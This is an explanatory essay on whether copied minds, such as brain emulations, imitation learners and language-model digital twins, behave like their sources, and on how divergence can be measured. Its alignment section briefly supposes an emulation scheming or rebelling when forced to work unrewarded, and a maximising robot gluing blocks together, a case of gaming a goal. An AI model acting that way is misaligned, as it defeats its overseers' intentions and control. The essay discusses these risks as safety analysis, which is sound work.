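# Why a copied mind may behave differently from its source, and how the difference can be measured

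## What a copied agent is and how one is made

A copied agent is a computer system built to behave as one particular person, animal or program would. Nobody has yet made one by copying a human brain, but cruder copies of people exist, as do working models of whole fly brains. Neuroscientists would like a brain they can experiment on freely, some people hope for a back-up of themselves, and some artificial intelligence researchers hope for a machine that shares a decent person's values. All of them need to know whether the copy will do what the original would have done.

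Ruth, a hypothetical advice columnist, retires after thirty years of answering readers' letters about money. Her newspaper wants a program that will keep answering letters as she would have. Ruth is the source and the program is the copy. The record is whatever the paper has measured or written down about her and can use to build the program. It includes her printed columns, perhaps her drafts, and perhaps, in a more far-fetched version, a scan of her brain. However large the record gets, it leaves out a good deal about Ruth.

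### The easy case: copying a program

Had Ruth been a program, the job would take seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford report from which later work on copying brains takes much of its vocabulary, give a compact way to see why. A system has an internal state x(t) at each moment t, receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

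Here f is the rule that carries the system from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns its state into visible behaviour. For a program, the code contains all of f and g, and a dump of the computer's memory contains the starting state. Anyone can copy all of it and check the copy bit by bit. If the hardware works correctly, two such copies behave differently only if they receive different inputs or draw different random numbers, and a programmer can make both copies draw the same random numbers.

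Nobody knows f, g or the starting state for Ruth. A brain scan is an attempt to recover them from her brain tissue. The other methods use only her inputs and outputs.

### Scanning a brain and running it

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain route into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, slice it and image the slices. The experts at the workshop behind the report thought the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to one another), sorts the cells into types and estimates how each one responds to its inputs. A computer runs the resulting model with a simulated body attached. If this works, the result is a whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain that reproduces its internal mechanisms.

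Whole-brain emulation rests on the hypothesis that a person's mind can be copied without understanding how it thinks, using a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they act on each other. This requires a level of detail below which the particulars stop mattering. An engineer can copy a computer, for example, by reproducing its bits and ignoring the electric currents underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation, and they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each cell.

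A scan of the brain's wiring also does not reveal how fast neurons fire or how strong a synapse is, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls for recordings of the living brain as well. The recordings have to come first, since the mapping destroys the brain. Complete wiring maps exist for the adult fruit fly. For humans, the largest piece mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimetre as of 2025, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* recounts, but the researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head. The scan's resolution was far too coarse to show a single cell, so the simulation can hardly be called a copy of him.

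The fly is a better example of what this route can produce. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 172,433 neurons inside a simulated body, based on the wiring diagram (the connectome) of one adult female fly's brain and nerve cord. Each neuron is a very simple model cell that adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Without tuning anything, the team took every setting from an earlier published model of the fly brain and connected the network to the body with two fixed rules.

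The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95% of 32 odour sources. When the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the figure fell to 18%. The measured wiring therefore accounts for much of the simulated fly's ability to navigate, but it doesn't reproduce everything a real fly's brain does. Of 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, seven met the criteria the team had written down beforehand. The escape pathway failed at its last step because a living fly has an electrical junction there that the wiring diagram lacks; once the team added it by hand, the signal got through. The software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter also got one wrong, so a cell that inhibits its neighbours in a real fly excites them in the model. A single odour activated 68% of the cells in one layer of the simulated fly's memory centre,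 compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly.

### Learning from actions or from writings

The newspaper can't scan Ruth's brain, so it will start from what she did. Imitation learning means training a system to choose the actions that a demonstrator chose. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, describes the usual method, which is to collect human actions and the circumstances of each, then train the learner to predict the action from the circumstances. For Ruth, the circumstance is a reader's letter and the action is her reply.

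Training aims to copy Ruth's policy, the rule π(a | s) that gives the probability that she takes action a in situation s. Ruth could not write this rule down if she tried. The record holds only samples from it, usually one reply per letter, and training adjusts the learner until its own policy gives high probability to the replies she wrote. Because one reply gives little information about how likely other replies were, Wyeth proposes also giving the learner measurements of the person's brain and body while she acts. These measurements would become more and more out of date as training goes on, so that the learner must predict her choice instead of finding it in the measurements.

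An easier method starts with a language model that already writes fluent prose. The builder trains it further on Ruth's columns, or pastes them in front of each new letter, and asks the model to reply as Ruth. Such a copy is called a digital twin, which is a language model given one person's answers or writings and set up to respond as that person would. A commenter on Wyeth's post describes a home-made version, called "sideloading", that relies on a very long prompt.

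Most of what a digital twin can do comes from other people's writing. That background is part of its prior, which is the set of assumptions about the source that a copying method starts with before it uses any of the source's record. Brain models also have priors. For example, Minnick and colleagues borrowed neuron settings from an earlier model, and those settings were a prior about how that fly's cells behave.

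How much the prior matters depends on the question. Thirty years of letters about mortgages and loans to brothers-in-law will guide the copy well when another reader asks about lending to a brother-in-law. But suppose no bank failed in those thirty years, and a reader writes in about the collapse of their bank. That letter is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the situations in the record. The copy will still reply, but its reply may reflect the prior more than it reflects Ruth.

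### Simulation and emulation

Researchers distinguish copies that reproduce only what a source does from copies that also reproduce how it does it. Zanichelli and colleagues, building on Sandberg and Bostrom, define a simulation as a copy that matches the source's outputs given the same inputs and starting conditions, regardless of its internal process. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal causal process as the source, at some chosen level of detail. In the notation above, an emulation must have the same f as the source, up to a relabelling of the states. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) compares two ways to forecast the weather. One extrapolates from the temperature and rain of previous days, while the other models the currents of the atmosphere, and their forecasts may well agree on many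 days.

The distinction between simulation and emulation matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because a builder can't check that a simulation gives the right output for every possible input. The builder can check only those inputs for which someone knows what the source did. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may capture the author's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. They give no experimental evidence for this, but the reasoning is sound, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what its author's brain was like.

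Calling a model an emulation does not mean that it is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative matter, and Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour corresponds with the original's. A careless emulation of Ruth, with a few thousand synapses of the wrong sign, could easily do worse on ordinary letters than a good digital twin. Usage also varies. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators, but in his essay for Asimov Press he does not count them as such because their architecture differs from the brain's.

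This distinction became the subject of a public dispute in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. Its chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the published code was based on a 2024 *Nature* paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues, and that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists wanted to know how the brain model could control the body when it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

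Lifelike movement is weak evidence that an agent is a copy. According to a reviewer, *The digital sphinx*, a paper whose subtitle asks whether a worm brain can control a fly body, also got convincing fly behaviour from a model with deliberately absurd biology after training it. The virtual flies that spread online later in 2026 did not do much better under inspection. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that one of them, which seemed to play a video game, had been overtrained on a single track and could not manage others.

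### Levels of success

After the Eon affair, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and success criteria. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed a set of these, arranged in levels, in 2008.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
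| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined into one map of that brain |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
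| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The copy counts as a continuation of the original person |

Level 5 is the first level at which an emulation is a copy of Ruth rather than of a generic human. It must resemble her brain more than any other brain and keep most of her memories and skills. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a program could answer one letter in five differently from Ruth and still be more like her than like anybody else. The fly experiments do not reach Level 5, because Minnick and colleagues compared their model with what biologists know of fruit flies in general. That comparison cannot show whether the model moves like the one female whose brain they used.

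At its strictest, level 6a requires passing a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the source cannot tell whether replies come from the source or the copy. Level 6c concerns whether the copy is the same person as the source. Philosophers could grant that a copy answers every letter exactly as Ruth would and still deny that it is Ruth. Sandberg and Bostrom include levels 6a to 6c for completeness but set them aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

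### Why alignment theorists care

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its owner or user wants, even when the system is cleverer than they are. Wyeth argues that copying is an existence proof that this is possible. An emulation made by scanning a person's brain and run faster than the original could outthink her, but it would start with her values and attachments, so it should want nearly what she wants. Eon Systems makes a commercial version of this promise in its *Announcement* (2026), which states that a good upload should be "aligned" with its owner's values and moral intuitions.

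Much of Wyeth's support for this comes from introspection. Wyeth would not exploit an emulation of Wyeth, and does not expect the emulation to scheme in return. Wyeth allows that other people might behave worse, that an emulation forced to work without reward might rebel, and that a one-time upload would drift from its original over the years. Wyeth is therefore confident only that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its source.

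Since nobody can scan a person in this way, the practical proposal is to train a program to imitate a person's behaviour until it amounts to an emulation of her. Michael Cohen has argued for imitation on safety grounds, and Wyeth reports that Cohen and Marcus Hutter consider it probably safe from existential catastrophe. Ruth has never tried to take over the world, so a program that does only what Ruth would do should not try either. Wyeth, however, suspects that imitation by very large neural networks is unsafe by default.

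Readers of the post also worried that some people are not fit to be copied. A perfect copy of a ruthless executive would be just as ruthless and would never sleep. Wyeth's answer is to copy many people and let them restrain one another, as people do now. Careful selection would help as well, but only to the extent that the copy resembles its source. Ruth's good character is a reason to trust her policy, but not the copy's policy where it differs from hers, whether because the scan missed a junction or because the prior filled in for a missing letter. Any proposal that relies on the copy is subject to those differences.

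The work theorists intend for such copies makes this harder. The copies would run faster than any person, perhaps for a long time, on problems that no reader ever sent to a columnist. Wyeth therefore names generalisation, meaning how a trained system behaves beyond its training examples, as the plan's main bottleneck.

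## What it means for a copy to behave differently

Divergence is a difference between how the copy behaves and how the source would behave in the same situation. This definition is hard to apply because the two may never be in quite the same situation. Ruth, for example, can telephone a reader before she answers a letter, and her program can't. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, avoids this problem by imagining that the person operates the machine by remote control. Her outputs then have the same format as the machine's, and any information she has that the machine lacks is another source of uncertainty when it predicts what she will do.

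"How the source would behave" is harder to pin down, because it can mean at least four things:

- Same acts: on each occasion, the copy does what the source does.
- Same probabilities: in each kind of situation in the record, the copy gives every act the probability that the source gives it.
- Same behaviour in new situations: the probabilities also agree where nobody has ever observed the source.
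- Same change over time: given the same experiences, the copy's probabilities shift as the source's would.

A copy can match its source's recorded acts without matching the probability of each act the source could have taken. For example, an archive that answers every letter in the record by reprinting Ruth's reply does what she did on every recorded occasion, but it gives all the probability to the reply she wrote that day. If she was undecided about a letter and it came in again, she might answer it the other way, while the archive would always reprint her original reply.

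A program could have Ruth's probabilities exactly right for every kind of letter in thirty years of columns, and still recommend something that would have appalled her when the letter about the collapsed bank arrives. The record can't rule this out, because many policies agree on everything in it and disagree elsewhere. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation learning, offers a way to quantify the problem using two environments. The measure is the probability that an imitator departs from the expert at any point in a run of fixed length, taken from whichever environment gives the larger value. An imitator could have a probability of 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The measure is also demanding because a single departure counts. A copy with an independent 1% chance of departing from Ruth on each letter has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 letters.

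Suppose, finally, that the program would answer every possible letter today just as Ruth would. Then a reader takes the advice, lends money to her brother-in-law and loses her house. Ruth would give stricter advice next week. A program with a fixed policy would not, so its answers would differ from Ruth's even though the program had not changed. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, it has the right g for her present state but the wrong f.

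Change over time needs its own test, because a model can predict a person well one step at a time without being able to generate her behaviour. The rule "she will do what she did last time" often forecasts well when it is given her actual last action at each step, but when run alone it repeats its first action forever. *Altered predictive control during memory suppression in PTSD* describes a check for this. Participants practised keeping memories out of mind, and unwanted memories intruded less often from one block of trials to the next. The researchers then ran their candidate models through 144 simulated cues to see which could produce the decline. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* describes a model in which a person's parameters change with practice and mood, but notes that the model doesn't explain the mechanism.

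### Putting numbers on the difference

Each month a magazine offers Ruth an extra column on the same terms, and she accepts 70% of the time. A copy that always accepts matches her choice on 70% of occasions, but a copy with her exact probabilities matches it on only 58%, because both accept on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of occasions and both refuse on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

A copy that accepts with probability q matches her on a fraction 0.3 + 0.4q of occasions. This fraction rises steadily with q, so an editor who picks copies by how often they match will end up with one that always accepts.

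The 58% figure assumes that the copy knows how often Ruth refuses but nothing about the particular occasion, so its choices are independent of hers. If she refuses whenever her sister is visiting, for example, a copy with access to her diary could match her every time.

Two standard measures compare the probabilities themselves. Write P(a) and Q(a) for the probabilities that two agents give to act a. The total variation distance between them is

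TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where the sum runs over all the acts. It goes from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for agents that never do the same thing. For the copy that always accepts, it is ½(|0.7 − 1| + |0.3 − 0|) = 0.3. For the copy with Ruth's probabilities, it is 0. Total variation is also the lowest rate of disagreement that two agents could achieve if someone tied their chances together, as a programmer can do by feeding two programs the same random numbers.

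The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a))

in units called nats. It is the average, over acts drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier the act is under P than under Q. If P ever produces an act that Q gives no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. The order of the two agents therefore matters. Ruth sometimes refuses, which the always-accepting copy never does, so KL(Ruth‖copy) is infinite. But that copy never does anything that Ruth wouldn't, so KL(copy‖Ruth) is only ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36.

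| Measure | Copy that always accepts | Copy that accepts 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of occasions on which it matches Ruth | 70% | 58% |
| Total variation distance | 0.3 | 0 |
| KL(Ruth‖copy) | infinite | 0 |
| KL(copy‖Ruth) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Average squared error as a forecast | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The last row shows the squared difference between each copy's probability of accepting, treated as a forecast, and what Ruth did (1 for accepting, 0 for refusing). Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities. The rate of matching acts lacks this property. In the long run, the usual training method for imitation minimises KL(source‖copy), so it should lead to the copy that sometimes refuses.

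One trained model can yield either copy, depending on how its user converts its probabilities into answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a Lithuanian workplace survey to test 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The analyst can get an answer by rounding the probability-weighted average rating, taking the most probable point or drawing a point at random according to the probabilities. A model that correctly gave Ruth a 70% chance of accepting would always accept under either of the first two methods. In the survey, the probabilities averaged over respondents came much closer to the spread of human answers than the rounded answers did.

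However, under a proper scoring rule, all fourteen models predicted a given person's answers worse than a table of how often other respondents gave each answer. This shows that "the same probabilities" can mean two things. A 70% probability could mean that one woman would give an answer on about 70 of 100 occasions, or that about 70 of 100 women would give it when each is asked once. A survey that asks each person once can measure only the spread across people.

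Copies can vary too little, like the copy that always accepts. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. The synthetic answers correlated 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the typical answer for the participant's profile, while the real participants' answers correlated only 0.44 with it. The synthetic answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the particular participant they were based on. Variation between repeated runs of the model was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained.

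Copies can also reproduce how much people's answers vary without predicting which person gives which answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, note that shuffling the copies' answers among the participants gives every person somebody else's answer but leaves the distribution for each question unchanged. They found a similar problem in a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. After fine-tuning, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the amount it captured of what sets a person apart on particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variation between people.

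An average accuracy score can hide these differences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that digital twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same language model with no information about the person scored 0.734. When calculated separately for each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged only 0.197.

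### The slot machine

In *Misbehaving Machines*, a philosopher's essay on brain emulation, Shores (2011) uses a casino slot machine to ask whether a copy of something unpredictable should do what the original does or be unpredictable in its own right. If an engineer duplicates every relevant physical property, the duplicate will show the same symbols as the original on every spin, and anybody who runs it first will know what the original is about to do. A duplicate that produces its own unpredictable results would show different symbols, but it would keep what Shores calls the machine's most important property, that chance governs it.

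A duplicate can produce the same symbols as the original machine without making the original predictable, because predictability depends on what the observer knows. A gambler playing the original can't predict it any better when the duplicate is locked in another room. An investigator who wants to know what the original did last Tuesday needs a duplicate that produces the same symbols, but this standard is too strict for most copies of people. If Ruth could receive the same month's offer twice, with only chance differing between the two occasions, she would make the same choice 58% of the time. Her exact copy would match her at least that often, so some researchers divide a copy's accuracy by the source's self-consistency.

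A copy needs the original's odds as well as unpredictable results of its own. A slot machine that pays out half as often as the one it replaces may be just as hard to predict, but it would change the casino's income. A copy of Ruth that decides on the magazine's offer by tossing a coin is less predictable than she is, and a worse copy of her. If a new slot machine has the same odds as the old one, it is an adequate replacement, even if it shows cherries when the old one would have shown lemons.

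Unlike an ordinary slot machine, a person changes as a result of what they do. Suppose that accepting in March leaves Ruth tired and less likely to accept in April. If she accepts in March and her copy refuses, their odds for April will differ even though nobody made an error in copying her. A test should therefore compare the probabilities of whole histories, such as accepting in March and refusing in April.

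Shores argues that the brain is so noisy that even a perfect emulation might diverge far from the original, so copying a person might produce somebody else. This may be right about identity, but it is weaker evidence that the copy's behaviour is inaccurate, because Ruth's own behaviour would also diverge if she could live the same year twice. The copy's behaviour is inaccurate only if it reaches some outcomes more or less often than she would.

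### Which differences matter

A copy whose probabilities match its source's exactly can still do things the source never did, because it may act many more times. Suppose Ruth gives ruinous advice once in every 10,000 letters on average. If she answers 5,000 letters in her career, she will more likely than not never do it. A copy that answers a million letters will do it about a hundred times, even though the total variation distance between them is 0.

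Two copies can also be equally far from their source and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose one copy differs from Ruth only by signing off "Yours" instead of "Best wishes" in 1% of its replies, and another differs only by telling 1% of its readers to hand their savings to a swindler. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.01 from her. A copy's average harm can exceed the source's by at most this distance times the worst possible harm, so a small distance is reassuring only if the worst possible harm is modest.

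Christiano objects to mimicry because a copy whose abilities differ from its source's may become less useful as it becomes more similar. In his example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds. In her other attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way she does. By many natural measures, it therefore resembles her most if it fails every time.

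If we treat the robot's failures as identical to hers, and she fails on 5% of trials, a robot that always fails has a KL(robot‖human) of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the robot ever succeeds slowly, the divergence is infinite, because she never does that. The robot that always fails is also closer to her by the rate of matching acts. It matches her on 5% of trials, while a robot that succeeds slowly on 95% of trials and fails on the rest matches her on 0.25%.

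Other measures give less perverse results but are no more helpful. The total variation distance is 0.95 both for the robot that always fails and for the robot that succeeds slowly 95% of the time. KL(human‖robot), the direction that ordinary training minimises, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot can never produce a three-second success. Christiano's point still holds, since the trainer wants a slow, successful stack, which the human never performs, and none of these measures singles it out.

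The main safety argument for copying is that the machine never does anything its user wouldn't do, but this isn't guaranteed if the machine can't match its user. A user who wants the blocks stacked shouldn't even want such a machine.

If someone describes the results only as "stacked" or "collapsed", a slow robot that fails 5% of the time matches the human perfectly. But choosing that description means deciding that speed doesn't matter, and seven extra seconds might matter a good deal for a robot handing instruments to a surgeon.

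### Remedies and their costs

Christiano says the most obvious response is to fall back on maximisation. The trainer can infer the human's goal from her behaviour and have the robot pursue it, or have the robot maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Either method could produce the slow stack. Christiano calls this response sensible and the only one that is really understood, but he would like to avoid some of the problems maximisation may bring. For example, a robot that maximises the number of standing piles might glue the blocks together, which nobody in the record did.

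In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human does some of the adapting. An evaluator program guesses which outputs came from the human and which came from the machine. Each tries to pass for the other, but the human must always complete the task. With the blocks, she would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the scheme to a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine can't learn to do so. The evaluator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. A machine that tries to collect stars to pass as human may then score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. The solution is for the human to stop collecting stars and for the evaluator to be retrained.

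The scheme can only produce behaviour that the human and the machine can both carry out in a way that the evaluator can't tell apart. In Christiano's example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, their "intersection" can't move at all. The procedure also takes a lot of human labour, and the human has to understand the evaluator's reasons well enough to adjust. For someone who wants a copy of a particular person, another difficulty is that the method changes the source. If Ruth drops every turn of phrase that the program can't manage, she is easier to copy because she has given up some of her usual ways of expressing herself. If she has already retired, she may not be available to adapt at all.

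One can instead leave the source alone and score the copy more heavily on some aspects of behaviour than others, as jessicat (2016) suggests in *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*. One method, moment matching, copies only summary features such as the mean and the variance. Suppose Ruth, asked how much to save each month, says £0 to half her readers and £1,000 to the other half. A copy matched only on mean and variance could draw its answers from a bell curve centred on £500, which she never recommends, and about one in six of its answers would be negative.

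The other method adds proper scoring rules together, for example one for the probability given to the source's acts and one for how well the averages match. The sum is still proper, so an exact copy still gets the best possible score. The weights on the rules matter only when exact copying is impossible, as it is for the robot. jessicat says it is unclear whether all this is safe, because the system may be acting dangerously wherever it departs from the human way of doing a task.

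Someone still has to choose the weights, and a record of what Ruth did doesn't show which departures she would have minded. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that cannot reproduce their expert everywhere. For one of their algorithms, the guaranteed limit on the learner's shortfall includes a term proportional to the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest behaviour the learner can manage, and more demonstrations do not shrink that term. They argue that since such a learner must make some mistakes, it has to act in its environment to find out which ones have serious consequences. They also recommend practising from situations the learner can reach by itself, because being able to finish a backflip from the halfway point is of little use to a humanoid robot that can never get there.

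## Chance and sensitivity to small differences

Even a copy that could do everything Ruth can do would not match her for long, because chance plays a part in what brains do. A neuron often responds differently when it gets the same input twice. Faisal, Selen and Wolpert, in *Noise in the nervous system*, trace part of the variation between repeats of an experiment, in cells and in behaviour, to many separate sources of random disturbance. This noise is the basis of Shores's claim that even a perfect emulation might turn into somebody else. The argument has four steps:

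1. Noise does useful work in the brain, so a faithful copy needs it.
2. The brain's noise is 1/f noise, also called pink noise, in which extreme events are common and each event affects later ones.
3. A copy with noise of this kind would undergo different random events from the original.
4. The two could therefore "veer off wildly" from each other, even if they began identical.

Shores cites several researchers on the usefulness of noise. Alex Pouget's team found that neurons send varying signals for the same stimulus, and that this variation helps the brain estimate its margin of error in a split-second decision, such as what to do when a car's brakes fail. A. F. Murray reported in 1991 that analogue noise helps neural networks learn, because errors lead them to try connections they would otherwise miss. If this is right, a copy without noise would think and learn worse than its source,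 but a builder can add noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a pseudo-random number generator. Its output eventually repeats, but the builder can choose one that takes far longer than a lifetime to do so.

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that noise rules out an exact one-to-one match between a brain and its emulation. But real brains have meaningful states despite their noise, so an emulation could too. They require only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

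They also use noise to answer people who think a brain emulation needs analogue hardware. A neuron's voltage can take any value within its range, while a digital computer can store only some of those values. According to Shores, they argue that this difference stops mattering once the gaps between the stored values are no larger than the random errors in the analogue system. Suppose that noise shifts a neuron's voltage by about a millivolt. A computer that stores the voltage to the nearest thousandth of a millivolt adds an error at least a thousand times smaller than the noise. Koene makes a similar point in *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with MIRI, an AI research institute. He says that nobody can duplicate a sound with infinite precision, but digital audio still captures what listeners want from it.

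Shores answers with an "argument for noise". Murray found that analogue noise helped networks adapt more than digital noise did, and Shores infers that the brain needs continuous variation, which gives its neurons an infinite array of possible configurations. This reply is weak because a program can vary a connection in steps much finer than the brain's noise. Any configuration the program misses is so close to one it can reach that the noise would hide the difference between them.

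### How wild is 1/f noise?

In 1/f noise, the power of the fluctuations at each frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Shores cites a review by Lawrence Ward as evidence that neural noise is 1/f noise, and the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot for the claim that such noise is "wild". Mandelbrot's examples come from stock markets, where crashes happen far more often than a bell curve predicts and one shock can affect the market for years. Shores concludes that the variance is infinite, and that anything can happen at any time and to any degree.

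A 1/f spectrum describes how fluctuations at one time relate to fluctuations at another, not how often extreme values such as crashes occur. A programmer can generate 1/f noise whose values follow an ordinary bell curve. Evidence that neural noise is 1/f noise is therefore evidence that its fluctuations are correlated over long periods, but not that extreme events occur.

The variance also becomes infinite only over infinite time. If someone observes the noise for a time T and ignores fluctuations faster than τ, the variance is proportional to ln(T/τ). With τ at one millisecond, this logarithm is 6.9 for one second and 28.6 for eighty years. The variance over eighty years is therefore about four times the variance over one second, and the typical fluctuation is only about twice as large.

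Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, because each one needs time to recover after it fires. Whatever the noise in Ruth's neurons is like, she has had it all her life, and thirty years of her columns are still recognisably the work of one person. This suggests that the same noise would not make her copy behave in arbitrary ways.

### How fast small differences grow

Noise need not be wild to separate two histories. In a chaotic system, a small difference grows roughly exponentially until it is as large as the system allows. A difference that starts at d and grows at rate L reaches a visible size D after a time

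t = (1/L) ln(D/d)

The time a copy stays close to its source grows only with the logarithm of the copying precision, so even a large gain in precision delays divergence only a little. The table shows how long a copy would stay close if L were 1 per second and a difference of 1 were visible.

| Starting error | Time until the difference is visible |
|---|---|
| 1 part in 256 (8 binary digits) | 5.5 seconds |
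| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 seconds |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 seconds |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ (52 binary digits) | 36 seconds |
| 10⁻¹⁵⁶³ | 1 hour |

Measuring Ruth's brain a million times more precisely, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², would buy less than 14 seconds.

Even with a perfect measurement, the copy would soon diverge from its source, because the computer adds errors of its own. Linssen and Koene explain that a simulation moves forward in discrete time steps, and that halving the step typically doubles the computation. With the simplest methods, it also roughly halves the error. In the example above, each doubling of the computation would therefore delay the divergence by about 0.7 seconds (ln 2). The computer also rounds its numbers. The usual 64-bit format uses 52 bits for a number's significant figures, but some brain models use 8 bits or fewer for the entire number, since small savings add up over a vast number of synapses.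 Analogue hardware would also introduce errors, through electrical noise, mismatched components and interference between neighbouring parts.

Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so the brain very plausibly contains chaos. If it does, no simulation can meet the strict standard of keeping its outputs within a fixed tolerance forever. They suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy's history would then be practically indistinguishable from one the original might have had.

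Small errors can fail this test if they are always in the same direction. Suppose noise moves some quantity up or down by 1 unit at each step, while an error moves it up by 0.1. After 100 steps, the noise has typically moved the quantity about 10 units up or down, and the error has moved it 10 units up. Coarse time steps cause errors like this. If a neuron's voltage leaks away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, 36.8% of it remains after 10 milliseconds. A program that takes 1-millisecond steps and removes a tenth of the voltage at each one always leaves too little, 34.9%.

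Rounding can also affect learning. A synapse stored in 8 bits has 256 possible strengths. If each experience should strengthen it by 0.1% of its range, rounding to the nearest level erases the change every time. After 500 such experiences, the synapse in Ruth's brain would have strengthened by half its range, while the copy's would be unchanged.

### One extra spike

Nobody knows the value of L for a human brain, but *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) tested whether a tiny disturbance grows in the brains of living, anaesthetised rats. The researchers recorded from 40 neurons in the area of cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They injected brief pulses of current into each neuron to imitate the input from another cell, and counted how often the neuron fired within the next 5 milliseconds.

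London and colleagues combined these counts with published data on the size of natural inputs and estimated that a single input from an excitatory neuron raises the receiving cell's chance of firing by 0.019. An excitatory neuron there connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra spike (a single firing of a neuron) should cause about 28 more, plus or minus 13. If nothing limited this growth, five rounds would produce about 17 million extra spikes.

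Inhibition limits the growth in extra spikes. Some of them occur in inhibitory neurons and cancel the effect of others, until extra and missing spikes appear at the same rate. To check their estimate, the researchers ran ten more experiments in which they triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded its neighbours with a 16-channel probe. In the first 10 to 20 milliseconds, each neighbour's firing rate rose by an average of 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second, compared with a predicted rise of 0.04 to 0.08.

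If each round takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, extra spikes at first multiply at a rate of roughly 170 to 330 per second, hundreds of times faster than in the table above. On this evidence, a copy with one wrong spike would soon have a different pattern of spikes in that part of its brain.

But the network quickly loses any trace of which spike was added, so exact patterns of spikes can't carry information dependably. London and colleagues infer that the cortex probably relies mainly on average firing rates across many neurons. This counts against Shores, because a copy could then mistime every individual spike and still get the averages right.

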